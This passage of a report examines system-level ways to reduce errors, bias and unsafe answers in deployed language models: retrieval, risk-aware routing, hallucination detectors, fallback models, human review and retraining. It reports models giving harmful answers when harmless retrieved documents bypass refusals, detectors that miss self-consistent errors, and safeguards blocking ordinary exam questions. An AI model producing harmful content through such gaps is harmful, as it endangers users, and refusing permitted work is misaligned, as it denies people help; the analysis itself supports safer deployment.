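The balanced collection moved both models closer to choosing men and women equally, and the skewed one made them choose men far more often. The search made the skew worse, because the top result described a man 90% of the time. Retrieving five documents instead of one reduced the effect. The prompt told the models to answer from the supplied text, so the results partly measure how well they follow instructions, but most RAG systems give the same instruction.

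Refusals can make such results misleading. Gemma 2 9B refused 89% of the political questions without documents and 15.5% with one. Its bias score, which counts a refusal as neutral, moved further from zero, from −0.10 to −0.165, yet the answers it did give became much more balanced. The refusal rates and scores imply that it gave 21 liberal answers and one conservative answer without documents, and 101 liberal and 68 conservative answers with one.

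The embedding model can also favour one group. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, trained versions of a small embedding model with different leanings and connected 40 of them to six language models. The bias of the answers followed a straight line:

answer bias = *s* × search bias + the language model's own bias + a remainder

All the biases run from −1 to 1, and *s* measures how strongly the model follows the document. Suppose *s* is 0.5, the model's own bias is −0.4 and the remainder is zero. A neutral search would leave the answers with a bias of −0.4. Bringing that to zero would take a search bias of +0.8, which means returning the other side's documents 90% of the time.

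Kim and colleagues found that a search biased in the opposite direction could offset even the bias of Llama 3.1 405B, a model several thousand times larger than the embedding model. In a public service, however, users who follow the links would see a lopsided set of sources. The deployer would also have to rebalance the search whenever it changed the language model.

Zhao and colleagues reorder the results instead of retraining the embedding model. They estimate how much each position in the ranking influences a given language model, then choose relevant documents that keep the predicted bias small. This reduced bias in most of their tests. The method requires every document to be labeled by group or viewpoint, which is feasible for statements from two political camps but much harder for a page about housing benefit.

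Experiments have produced conflicting results on how retrieving ordinary documents affects stereotyping. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, by Parihar and Cheng (2026), gave Llama 3 8B five passages from Wikipedia or the wider web. The model's bias fell on nine of ten characteristics and rose on the tenth, socio-economic status. Its overall score, where lower is better, fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. But according to Parihar and Cheng, the earlier *No Free Lunch* (2024) found that retrieval made models less fair even when the researchers had removed biased content from the collection. They point out that the earlier experiment used documents of only a sentence or two. That might explain the conflict, but nobody has tested both kinds of document in the same way, and Parihar and Cheng ran each of their tests only once.

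Asking the model to reason step by step removed the benefit. It raised the overall bias score from 2.33 to 3.41 when the model had passages from Wikipedia, but made almost no difference without retrieval. In *BiasFreeBench*, an instruction to reason about how to avoid bias had improved most models' scores. Parihar and Cheng asked only for general reasoning, which may give a model more room to argue from a stereotype. A deployer that adds reasoning to improve accuracy should repeat its bias tests with the retrieved documents included.

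### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals. An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and 82% of those answers came with paragraphs that automated judges considered safe. With only safe paragraphs, GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

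Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added dangerous details from memory. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a harmful question asked on its own, but not when its task looks like summarising documents. Even one document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

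But "safe" documents may still have contained useful details, since An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two models both flagged it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this more carefully with 346 harmful questions. They compared no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, and documents on unrelated subjects such as gardening. All five models gave the most harmful answers when the documents included the answer. When the documents covered the subject but not the answer, three models gave harmful answers at roughly the same rate as with no documents, or a lower one. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher, and only Qwen2.5 7B's was clearly higher. In response to a question about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen stated that the documents didn't explain how to do it, but still gave an explanation.

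Harmless documents can make a model less safe, but the effect depends heavily on the model. The documents' content matters more than their length, and unrelated documents produced the fewest harmful answers. Both experiments left out the system prompts and filters that a real service would add, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small open models. A deployer should test the safety of the whole system with retrieval switched on, because a good result for the model alone may not hold for the whole system.

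Some answers given with unrelated documents seemed safe only because the documents lacked the relevant information. When asked about a method of causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without documents called the request inappropriate and suggested where to find support. With documents about gardening, it replied only that they didn't cover the subject. Someone who mentions suicide to a benefits assistant could get the same kind of reply, with no helpline number. The system should recognise such a message before it searches.

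## Experiments with risk-aware routing

Risk-aware routing looks for signs of danger in a request and handles it differently if it finds any, as when a benefits assistant checks for a suicidal message before it searches for documents. In the more successful recent experiments, diverting between 7.5% and 28% of requests kept about 60% or more of a model's errors from reaching users. Routing works badly on errors the model makes with confidence, and a second model helps only if its mistakes differ from the first model's.

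### Signals and actions

Every router combines a signal, a threshold and an action. The signal is a property of the request or the answer that software can measure. When it crosses the threshold, the system takes the action.

A router can judge a question's risk with the least computation from its topic, such as an appeal deadline. It can also use the user's situation, for example if someone mentions an eviction next week. Both are available before the model writes anything. Measuring the model's uncertainty or checking its finished answer takes more computation, but can catch mistakes on topics nobody thought to list.

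The action might be to call a stronger model, search again, abstain or bring in a person. It might also be to use a narrower template, such as a sentence written by staff into which ordinary software inserts this year's earnings limit. In *Multi-Layered Framework for LLM Hallucination Mitigation in High-Stakes Applications* (2025), a tutorial that draws on financial services, a supervisory program makes these decisions and escalates whenever confidence falls below a level set by policy.

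Two medical benchmarks from October 2026 also let the model ask for missing information. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) makes it choose between answering, asking, abstaining and escalating. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) found that counting questions and handovers separately shows differences between models that don't appear in a single abstention rate. For example, a carer who hasn't said how much she would earn needs a follow-up question, and sending her to an adviser would waste both their time.

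### Routing to save money

Much of the routing technology comes from attempts to cut costs. FrugalGPT, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, sent each question to a cheap model first and moved on to a more expensive one only if a scoring model gave the answer a low score. RouteLLM, by Isaac Ong and colleagues, used people's preferences between answers to learn which questions needed the stronger model. ReDAct (2026) adapts routing to make agents more reliable. A small model passes individual steps to a large one when it is uncertain, because an early mistake can ruin the steps that follow.

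A router built to save money mainly predicts how difficult a question is, but risk also depends on how much harm an error would do. "How long do I have to appeal?" is an easy question, so such a router would leave it with the cheap model, even though a wrong answer could make the claimant lose the chance to appeal. The router would also count as a success if average quality barely fell, even if all the extra errors were about appeals.

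### Measuring the model's uncertainty

The simplest measure of uncertainty is the probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer. It takes almost no extra computation, but it partly reflects wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on one earnings limit, yet split it between "£200 a week" and "200 pounds per week". In a variant called P(True), the model receives its own answer and a prompt to judge whether it is true. The measure is then the probability it gives to the word "True". Some closed models do not provide these probabilities.

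Semantic entropy gets around the wording problem. The system asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. In the simplest version, if *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, then:

entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If ten answers all give a limit of £200, the entropy is 0. If six give £200, three give £150 and one gives £180, the entropy is 0.90. But the entropy is also 0 if all ten give last year's limit of £150.

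In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this blind spot matters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. They tested several detectors on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The table gives each detector's range of scores. The score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

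| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did well on errors that vary across repeated answers, but no better than guessing on self-consistent errors. ThePoor result is partly true by definition, because the test selects errors on which the repeated answers agree. It is still a serious weakness, because as models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer but self-consistent errors did not.

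A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, so it normally requires an open model. But the second model only has to read the finished answer. On Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors in science, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen. A deployer with enough marked answers to train the probe could therefore use an open model to check a closed one.

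To save compute, *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) runs a second model only when the first model's answers partly agree. The second model helped even when it was weaker than the first. But a self-consistent error produces full agreement, so this rule would never send it to the second model.

### Checking an answer against its sources

*Token-Level Truth*, from vLLM (an open-source project for running language models), describes HaluGate, a detector that compares an answer with the source text supplied for it. A small classifier first determines whether the request needs a factual answer. If it does, a token-level detector flags each word or part of a word in the answer that the retrieved text or tool output doesn't support. Another classifier then checks whether the source contradicts the flagged words, supports them, or does neither, and the software removes the flag from any that it supports.

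The token-level detector alone reached an F1 score of 59%. It missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were false alarms. To remove these false alarms, vLLM added the classifier that reviews the flags. This classifier sees only the flagged text, so it can't catch the hallucinations that the detector missed. Even if it removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, the F1 score would rise only to about 69%. vLLM reports no score for the combined system. It also tried a single model that found and classified the errors, but that model scored only 21.7%.

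HaluGate's main advantage is speed. It typically adds 76 milliseconds to a reply, and 162 in the slowest cases, whereas vLLM estimates that a check by GPT-4 takes 2 to 5 seconds. vLLM also says that skipping requests that need no facts makes the system 72% more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate that such requests make up about 35% of traffic. Skipping them should save about a third of the work, unless they are unusually long.

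The deployer can set HaluGate to log a problem, add a warning or block the answer. If there is no source text, HaluGate can only label the answer as unverified.

### One detector, then two

Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong. Its detector catches 60% of the wrong answers and also flags 5% of the right ones. It flags 94 answers in total, 48 wrong and 46 right. Users see the other 906, including 32 wrong ones. If each handover costs £10, as in the earlier example, the service pays £940 to stop 48 errors, or about £20 per error.

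The deployer then runs a second detector, with the same rates, on the 906 remaining answers. If its misses are independent of the first detector's, it catches 60% of the 32 errors and flags 5% of the 874 right answers. If it misses the same errors as the first detector, it catches none of the 32 but may still flag 44 right answers.

| | Answers flagged | Answers shown | Errors shown | Error rate among answers shown |
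|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 1,000 | 80 | 8.0% |
| One detector | 94 | 906 | 32 | 3.5% |
| Two, with independent misses | 157 | 843 | 13 | 1.5% |
| Two, with the same misses | 138 | 862 | 32 | 3.7% |

If the two detectors miss errors independently, the second stops 19 more errors at about £33 each. If they miss the same errors, adding the second costs £440 and raises the error rate slightly, because the extra answers it withholds are all correct. A deployer can find out which case applies by running the second detector on errors the first one missed and counting how many it catches, which can't be worked out from its overall accuracy.

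### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The evidence conflicts on how much different models' errors overlap. Tan and colleagues found little overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found a great deal of overlap in current models. They compared five models at grading answers against set criteria, which is close to what a checker does in a deployed system. Two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The other three are cheap general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

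When the general-purpose models graded the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50% would have. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Passing uncertain cases from a decision model to a general-purpose one therefore gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated the same errors. Routing did save money, because the general-purpose models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models.

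Some of that overlap may come from wrong human labels, which make several correct models seem to share a mistake. The contrast with the older result may also reflect improvements in model accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. A checker from a different developer is probably the better choice, though Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest that this alone isn't enough.

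A less accurate model can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the main model. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a small specialised classifier searched medical text for harmful drug reactions. It tended to miss cautiously worded reports. A general-purpose language model caught these but raised more false alarms and was less accurate overall, at 83.4%. A router learned to send the language model only the 7% of cases where the classifier would probably fail and the language model would probably succeed. The language model got 89% of those right.

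### Errors avoided and requests diverted

*Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses the number of tokens a model generates as a signal of difficulty, which is available even when the model's workings are hidden. Reasoning models tend to write more when they have trouble with a problem. Zellinger and Thomson ran three such models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and treated the questions with the longest output as ones to hand to a human expert.

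The table gives their results per 1,000 questions for two of the models, alongside those of *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), which tested a system for classifying orthopaedic notes on about 5,000 cases. The last two columns show how many requests the system diverted for each error it avoided, and how many it would have needed to divert if it had picked at random.

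| | Diverted | Errors before | Errors after | Diverted per error avoided | Same, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, mathematics | 75 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| DeepSeek R1, mathematics | 200 | 58 | 24 | 6 | 17 |
| Orthopaedic notes | 277 | 285 | 113 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

More than a quarter of the orthopaedic system's predictions were wrong to begin with, which is the main reason it seems the most efficient. Its signal was only about twice as good as chance, compared with about nine times for Qwen3's. After the orthopaedic system diverted 28% of the cases, 15.6% of the predictions it accepted were still wrong. The Qwen3 result is less certain than it looks because it rests on just 14 errors in 500 answers.

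The signal failed on OpenAI's o3, where diverting the longest answers did not improve accuracy. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's optimisation of the reasoning process weakened the link between length and difficulty. A deployer can't assume that a signal which works on one model will work on its successor.

The same experiment shows that saving money can undo a reduction in harm. To speed the system up, Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. Llama could answer a question, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to the expert. When Llama answered 60% of the questions itself, the version with DeepSeek R1 was 37% faster and 46% cheaper. Accuracy stayed above 90%, as they report, but the average fell from 96% to 91%, so the error rate more than doubled. In the version with Qwen3, the error rate rose from about 1% to 7%,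 while the cost fell by only 12%.

### Routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI deployed a router to hundreds of millions of people in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on measured correctness, but also on which answers users preferred and when they switched models. The router's choice affected how often users got false answers, since on SimpleQA without web access the fast model answered 47% of questions wrongly and the reasoning model 40%.

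On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. It said that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from users by explaining that the system switched models for one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

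How much routing helped is unclear. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported a 65–80% drop in replies that fell short of the company's standards, but the drop followed an update to the default model, so it doesn't measure the effect of routing. By May 2026, OpenAI was also using summaries of earlier conversations as a signal, because risk can build up gradually without any single message looking alarming.

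In December 2025, OpenAI switched off automatic routing to reasoning models for free users and those on its cheapest subscription (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) attributes this to a fall in daily use, because people preferred fast answers to better ones. According to The Decoder, the change also ended the forwarding of messages that showed distress, which OpenAI justified by citing the safety scores of the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant. That judgement about the model may have been fair, but the change shows the risk of building a safety route into a convenience feature that may later be removed for commercial reasons.

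### Claude's fallback to an older model

Claude Fable's fallback routes requests in the opposite direction, from a stronger model to a weaker Opus model, when they are flagged for possible misuse in a few fields, such as biology and cybersecurity. The weaker model can do less damage if the request is dangerous, and a user with a harmless request still gets an answer. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the system refused, so Anthropic can set a more cautious threshold.

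Users did not always know when the safeguards had acted. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had planned to alter requests or steer Fable 5 without telling the user in a narrow set of cases. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 within 48 hours.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic audited the whole system with the fallback switched on. One model conducted about 720 simulated investigations, trying to draw out bad behaviour, and another graded the results. The fallback caused minor regressions on several measures because it sometimes handed the conversation to a model that less reliably behaves as Anthropic intends. Anthropic points out that this model is also less capable of giving harmful help, and that scores this low mostly reflect slight assistance.

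Opus 4.8 is the more likely cause. It took over after cybersecurity flags, while Opus 5 took over after flags in biology and AI research. Anthropic had rated Opus 5 its best-aligned model at release, ahead of Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1's own weights later scored slightly worse than Opus 5. A deployer choosing a substitute should test each candidate on the kind of request it will receive, since a model that is safer in general may be worse on those requests.

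The fallback also made Fable 5 hard for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a log separate from the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

Without the fallback, flagged requests were refused, which could greatly lower a score. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the fallback on, and 56% when it counted refusals as failures. So the safeguards flagged at least 37% of these exam questions, and Opus 4.8 answered that 37% correctly. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate for diverted tasks was 17.6%.

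Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still block some harmless requests. A deployer that uses a fallback model should record which model wrote each answer. Without that record, it can't tell whether a rise in errors comes from the main model, the fallback or a classifier that now diverts more requests.

### Whether reviewers catch what they are sent

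Zellinger and Thomson assume that the human expert answers every question instantly and correctly, but real reviewers miss errors. OpenAI had people check factual claims from GPT-5's answers that its automated grader had already judged, and the people agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader had tended to catch more of the real errors than the people had.

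Reviewers also mark correct answers as errors. *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* used a model to find patients who lived in care homes. At one of the two hospital systems, human reviewers first marked 35 of the model's answers as false positives, but the reviewers turned out to be wrong.

Experts can notice problems that an automated check would miss, though. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed 20 recommendations from a model. Nineteen matched the medical guidelines, but the physicians agreed with only 13. They found incorrect content in three explanations, all of it clinically significant, and important omissions in six cases. Guidelines leave room for judgement about individual patients, so these figures don't show whether the physicians or the model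 was right when they disagreed.

None of these studies tested a live queue, where reviewers work under time pressure and see a fluent draft before forming their own view. In the 1,000-answer example, if reviewers correct 75% of the 48 wrong answers the detector sends them and introduce errors into 5% of the 46 right ones, about 14 of the reviewed answers would be wrong. Users would then get about 46 wrong answers in total, instead of the 32 they would get with perfect review.

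The more cases a system refers to staff, the more its accuracy depends on theirs. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* reached 100% accuracy by referring 54% of cases to counsellors and assuming they were always right. If the counsellors were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 95%, and at 80% it would be 89%. Staff can also become overloaded, a problem that *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) builds into the decision to defer.

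A better model can make reviewing harder. If only 8 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would flag about 5 wrong answers and 50 right ones. Reviewers who approve ten drafts for every one they correct may stop reading closely. A deployer can test for this by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, while ensuring that none of these drafts reaches a user.

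### Whether routing treats groups equally

A router can help one group more than another even when it applies the same rule to both. *Evaluating fine-tuned, embedding-based, and zero-shot models for aspect-based sentiment analysis* tested classifiers that labeled the tone of news articles and sent their least confident labels to a language model. In Slovenian, the language model corrected 45 of the 774 labels it received and made 16 correct ones wrong. In Serbo-Croatian, it corrected 234 of 3,723 but made 190 correct ones wrong. The net gain was 37 per 1,000 labels sent in Slovenian and 12 in Serbo-Croatian, a difference that a combined average would have hidden. Language may not be the only cause, because the two tests used different classifiers and sent different shares of the articles to the language model.

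Extra handovers make a group wait longer, as in the earlier example of recent migrants. A distress detector can also flag a group too rarely. If it was trained mostly on one dialect, it may overlook someone who describes despair in another, and that person would never reach the model or staff member meant to help.

The swapped-name test for bias also works on routers, and the deployer can swap standard phrasing for non-native phrasing in the same way. The deployer should compare how often the system diverts each version, then compare the error rates in the answers each group sees, because one group can still see more errors when the system diverts both groups' prompts equally often.

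## How these measures compare with retraining

Few experiments have compared a system-level mitigation with retraining on the same task, and most of those used small open models. Retrieval usually works better than fine-tuning for supplying new facts. Fine-tuning can work better for teaching a skill or a habit, such as abstaining, though the habit may not carry over well to new subjects. In BiasFreeBench, prompting reduced bias more than training did, but the training data seemed quite different from the test data.

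### Supplying new facts

An early comparison, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), tested three small models on 910 multiple-choice questions about American events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. It compared retrieving Wikipedia passages about the events with fine-tuning the models on those passages, either alone or with ten paraphrases of each.

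| Model | Unaided | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with paraphrases | Paraphrases and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Fine-tuning on the original passages barely helped two of the models and made Llama 2 worse. Paraphrases helped more, which suggests that a model has to be trained on a fact in several forms to learn it. Retrieval worked best with the original weights. Its task was also easy, because GPT-4 had written the questions from the same passages.

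*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, using more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024. Mistral 7B got 28% right unaided, 32% after fine-tuning on articles about those events and 65% with retrieval. However, it got 81% right after fine-tuning on questions and answers. The four results were in the same order for the other two models.

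That 81% is weaker evidence for fine-tuning than it looks. One model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so the fine-tuned model may have seen many of the answers in training. It also only had to pick one of four options, and may have learned what correct options tend to look like. Carers don't supply options when they ask a question, and no deployer can write training questions for every situation a carer might describe.

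Newer work has narrowed the gap without relying on practice questions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes EntiGraph, a method that turns a small collection of documents into a large, varied set of synthetic texts. The paper reports that further training on those texts raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2% when it answered without documents to consult. That increase is more than 80% of the gain from retrieval, and training and retrieval worked well together in this case.

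Retrieval also has weaknesses. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval and training with 117 recent news articles in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*. Retrieving the best-matching article worked nearly as well as giving the model the right one, but retrieving five shorter passages worked much less well. Retrieval often lowered scores on seven general tests by more than training did, presumably because it added news to unrelated questions. A deployer can avoid this by searching only when a question needs it.

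Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when the model needs to learn a skill. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) compared the two methods at predicting how an environment changes after an action. Fine-tuning did better with only minor exceptions, and combining the two did best. *CRMA* (2026) recommends retrieval for looking things up and fine-tuning for questions that require inference. Retrieval won only 40–59% of comparisons on each of the paper's three document collections, so the division isn't sharp.

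Retrieval suits facts that change, such as the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, because people can update the source a model looks up but can't correct last year's limit in its weights in the same way. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports that the team building a search assistant for live events chose retrieval for similar reasons. They could update the listings without retraining, and check what the search had found separately from what the model wrote.

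### When fine-tuning causes hallucination

Teaching a model new facts can damage its memory of old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S ever answered them correctly over many attempts. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did so, its accuracy on other questions fell. The results fitted a simple equation:

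accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

*K* is the share of training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the share that are unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half the examples are known facts and half are unknown, and the model learns them all, the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. If training stops before the model learns any of the unknown facts, the predicted accuracy is 40.6%. The worst case was training on unknown facts alone. The model still answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best when the researchers stopped training early, but 55.8% when they continued until it had learned every example.

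In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

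Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause by training a model on invented facts. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even with a million new facts. This suggests that the forgetting comes from interference between similar items more than from a lack of space or a general habit of guessing. If so, training a model on new rules for Carer's Allowance would put its knowledge of similar benefits most at risk.

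Stopping early prevents most of the damage but leaves most of the new facts unlearned. Kaplan and colleagues did better with self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. On Alpaca, a more typical set of training examples, the method reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps. Fine-tuning on new facts is therefore less dangerous than it was in 2024, if deployers control the training procedure and test the model on facts they did not mean to change.

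### Teaching a model to abstain

R-Tuning is the best-known way to train a model to abstain. The developer asks the model a set of questions, keeps the correct answers, replaces the wrong ones with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) compared R-Tuning with a prompt that asks the model to abstain when unsure in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They trained only on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and tested on TriviaQA and three other sets.

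The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on two scales from 0 to 100. The answer score falls when the model gives wrong answers or stops giving right ones. The abstention score falls when the model guesses at questions the original model got wrong, or declines questions the original got right.

| Test | Answer score, prompt | Answer score, R-Tuning | Abstention score, prompt | Abstention score, R-Tuning |
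|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.7 | 77.3 | 35.3 | 71.6 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 61.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 | 78.1 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 83.3 | 69.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 | 14.6 | 64.0 | 96.1 |

On TriviaQA, R-Tuning doubled the abstention score with almost no drawback. On web searches and science questions, it made the model too cautious, and for web searches both methods scored 58.7 on the researchers' combined measure. The newer Qwen3 8B gained less from training because it already followed the prompt better. On SciQ, its abstention score rose only from 44.5 to 45.1.

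Better training data can recover the lost answers. An, Lou and colleagues' method, GeoDe, uses a probe on the model's activations to leave out borderline questions, so the model trains only on those it clearly can or can't answer. On SciQ, one version brought Llama's answer score back up to 81.9 and kept its abstention score at 58.5.

Training a soft prompt involves far fewer parameters than retraining the model. For Gemma 3 12B, Siddiqui and colleagues trained 1.16 million parameters, equal to 0.009% of the number in the model. R-Tuning would adjust all 12.3 billion of the model's parameters, and QLoRA, a less demanding form of fine-tuning, would train about 148 million added ones. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't run either method, so these figures don't show which works best. They did compare soft prompts with written prompts, and the table shows some of the results per 1,000 questions.

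| Model and test | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web questions | No mitigation | 450 | 520 | 30 |
| | "Reply 'I don't know'" | 457 | 480 | 63 |
| | Soft prompt | 517 | 413 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | No mitigation | 220 | 673 | 107 |
| | "Reply 'I don't know'" | 153 | 473 | 373 |
| | Soft prompt | 190 | 643 | 167 |
| Gemma 3 12B, SimpleQA | No mitigation | 90 | 872 | 38 |
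| | "Reply 'I don't know'" | 83 | 850 | 67 |
| | Soft prompt | 103 | 863 | 33 |

The soft prompt was clearly better on web questions. On medical questions, the written instruction avoided 200 wrong answers and lost 67 right ones, while the soft prompt avoided 30 wrong answers and lost 30 right ones. A medical service should therefore prefer the written instruction, which anyone can type. Neither made much difference on SimpleQA. The Gemma model had no instruction training, which probably put the written instruction at a disadvantage.

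### What a new version achieves

Most deployers benefit from retraining by upgrading to the developer's next model, and the gains can be large. OpenAI reports that on all three of its hard prompt sets, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were more than 60% lower on the set of medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% lower on the other two.

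This isn't a clean test of training against system-level measures, because OpenAI didn't report how GPT-5.5 Instant would have done with a better prompt, retrieved documents or a second model checking its answers. Deployers need that comparison. OpenAI also doesn't explain which of the many differences between the models reduced the errors. The new model may abstain more, as GPT-5 mini did when its prompt allowed it to, and OpenAI gives no figures for answers lost this way. Sol's replies were also about a fifth shorter on one health test, which leaves fewer chances for error, though that alone couldn't account for a 60% fall.

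The new version, Sol, was also worse in some areas. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% for the latest GPT-5.5 Instant to 9.9% for Sol, although OpenAI saw no increase in live testing. Sol also did worse on gore and sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI relies on an extra safeguard outside the model, so even a developer that can retrain its model uses system-level measures for problems that training doesn't fix.

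In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) provide a closer comparison between newer models and a system-level measure. They asked 27 models 300 questions about things added to the video game Minecraft after the cut-off date of the document collection, so the right reply was to admit not knowing. Neither newer nor larger models were significantly better at this. A single retrieval of five passages improved performance in 38 of 40 configurations, each being one model with reasoning on or off.

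Letting the models request up to two further searches raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%, and made the models admit ignorance less often in 30 of the 40 configurations. The finding about newer models depends on how strict the grading is. Thakur and colleagues counted a model's claim that the new item didn't exist as a failure. Several recent models made this claim, and the result changes if it counts as an abstention. Joren and colleagues had also found that retrieval made older models abstain less, so a deployer can't assume that retrieval will have the same effect on its own model.

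### Who should retrain

The best argument for retraining is that a fix in the weights reaches every product built on the model, whereas Anthropic's system prompt protects only the users of Anthropic's own chat service. Retraining also adds no extra step to each request. If a service retrieves five passages of 400 tokens for each question, the model must process two billion more tokens over a million questions, and each search can also fail.

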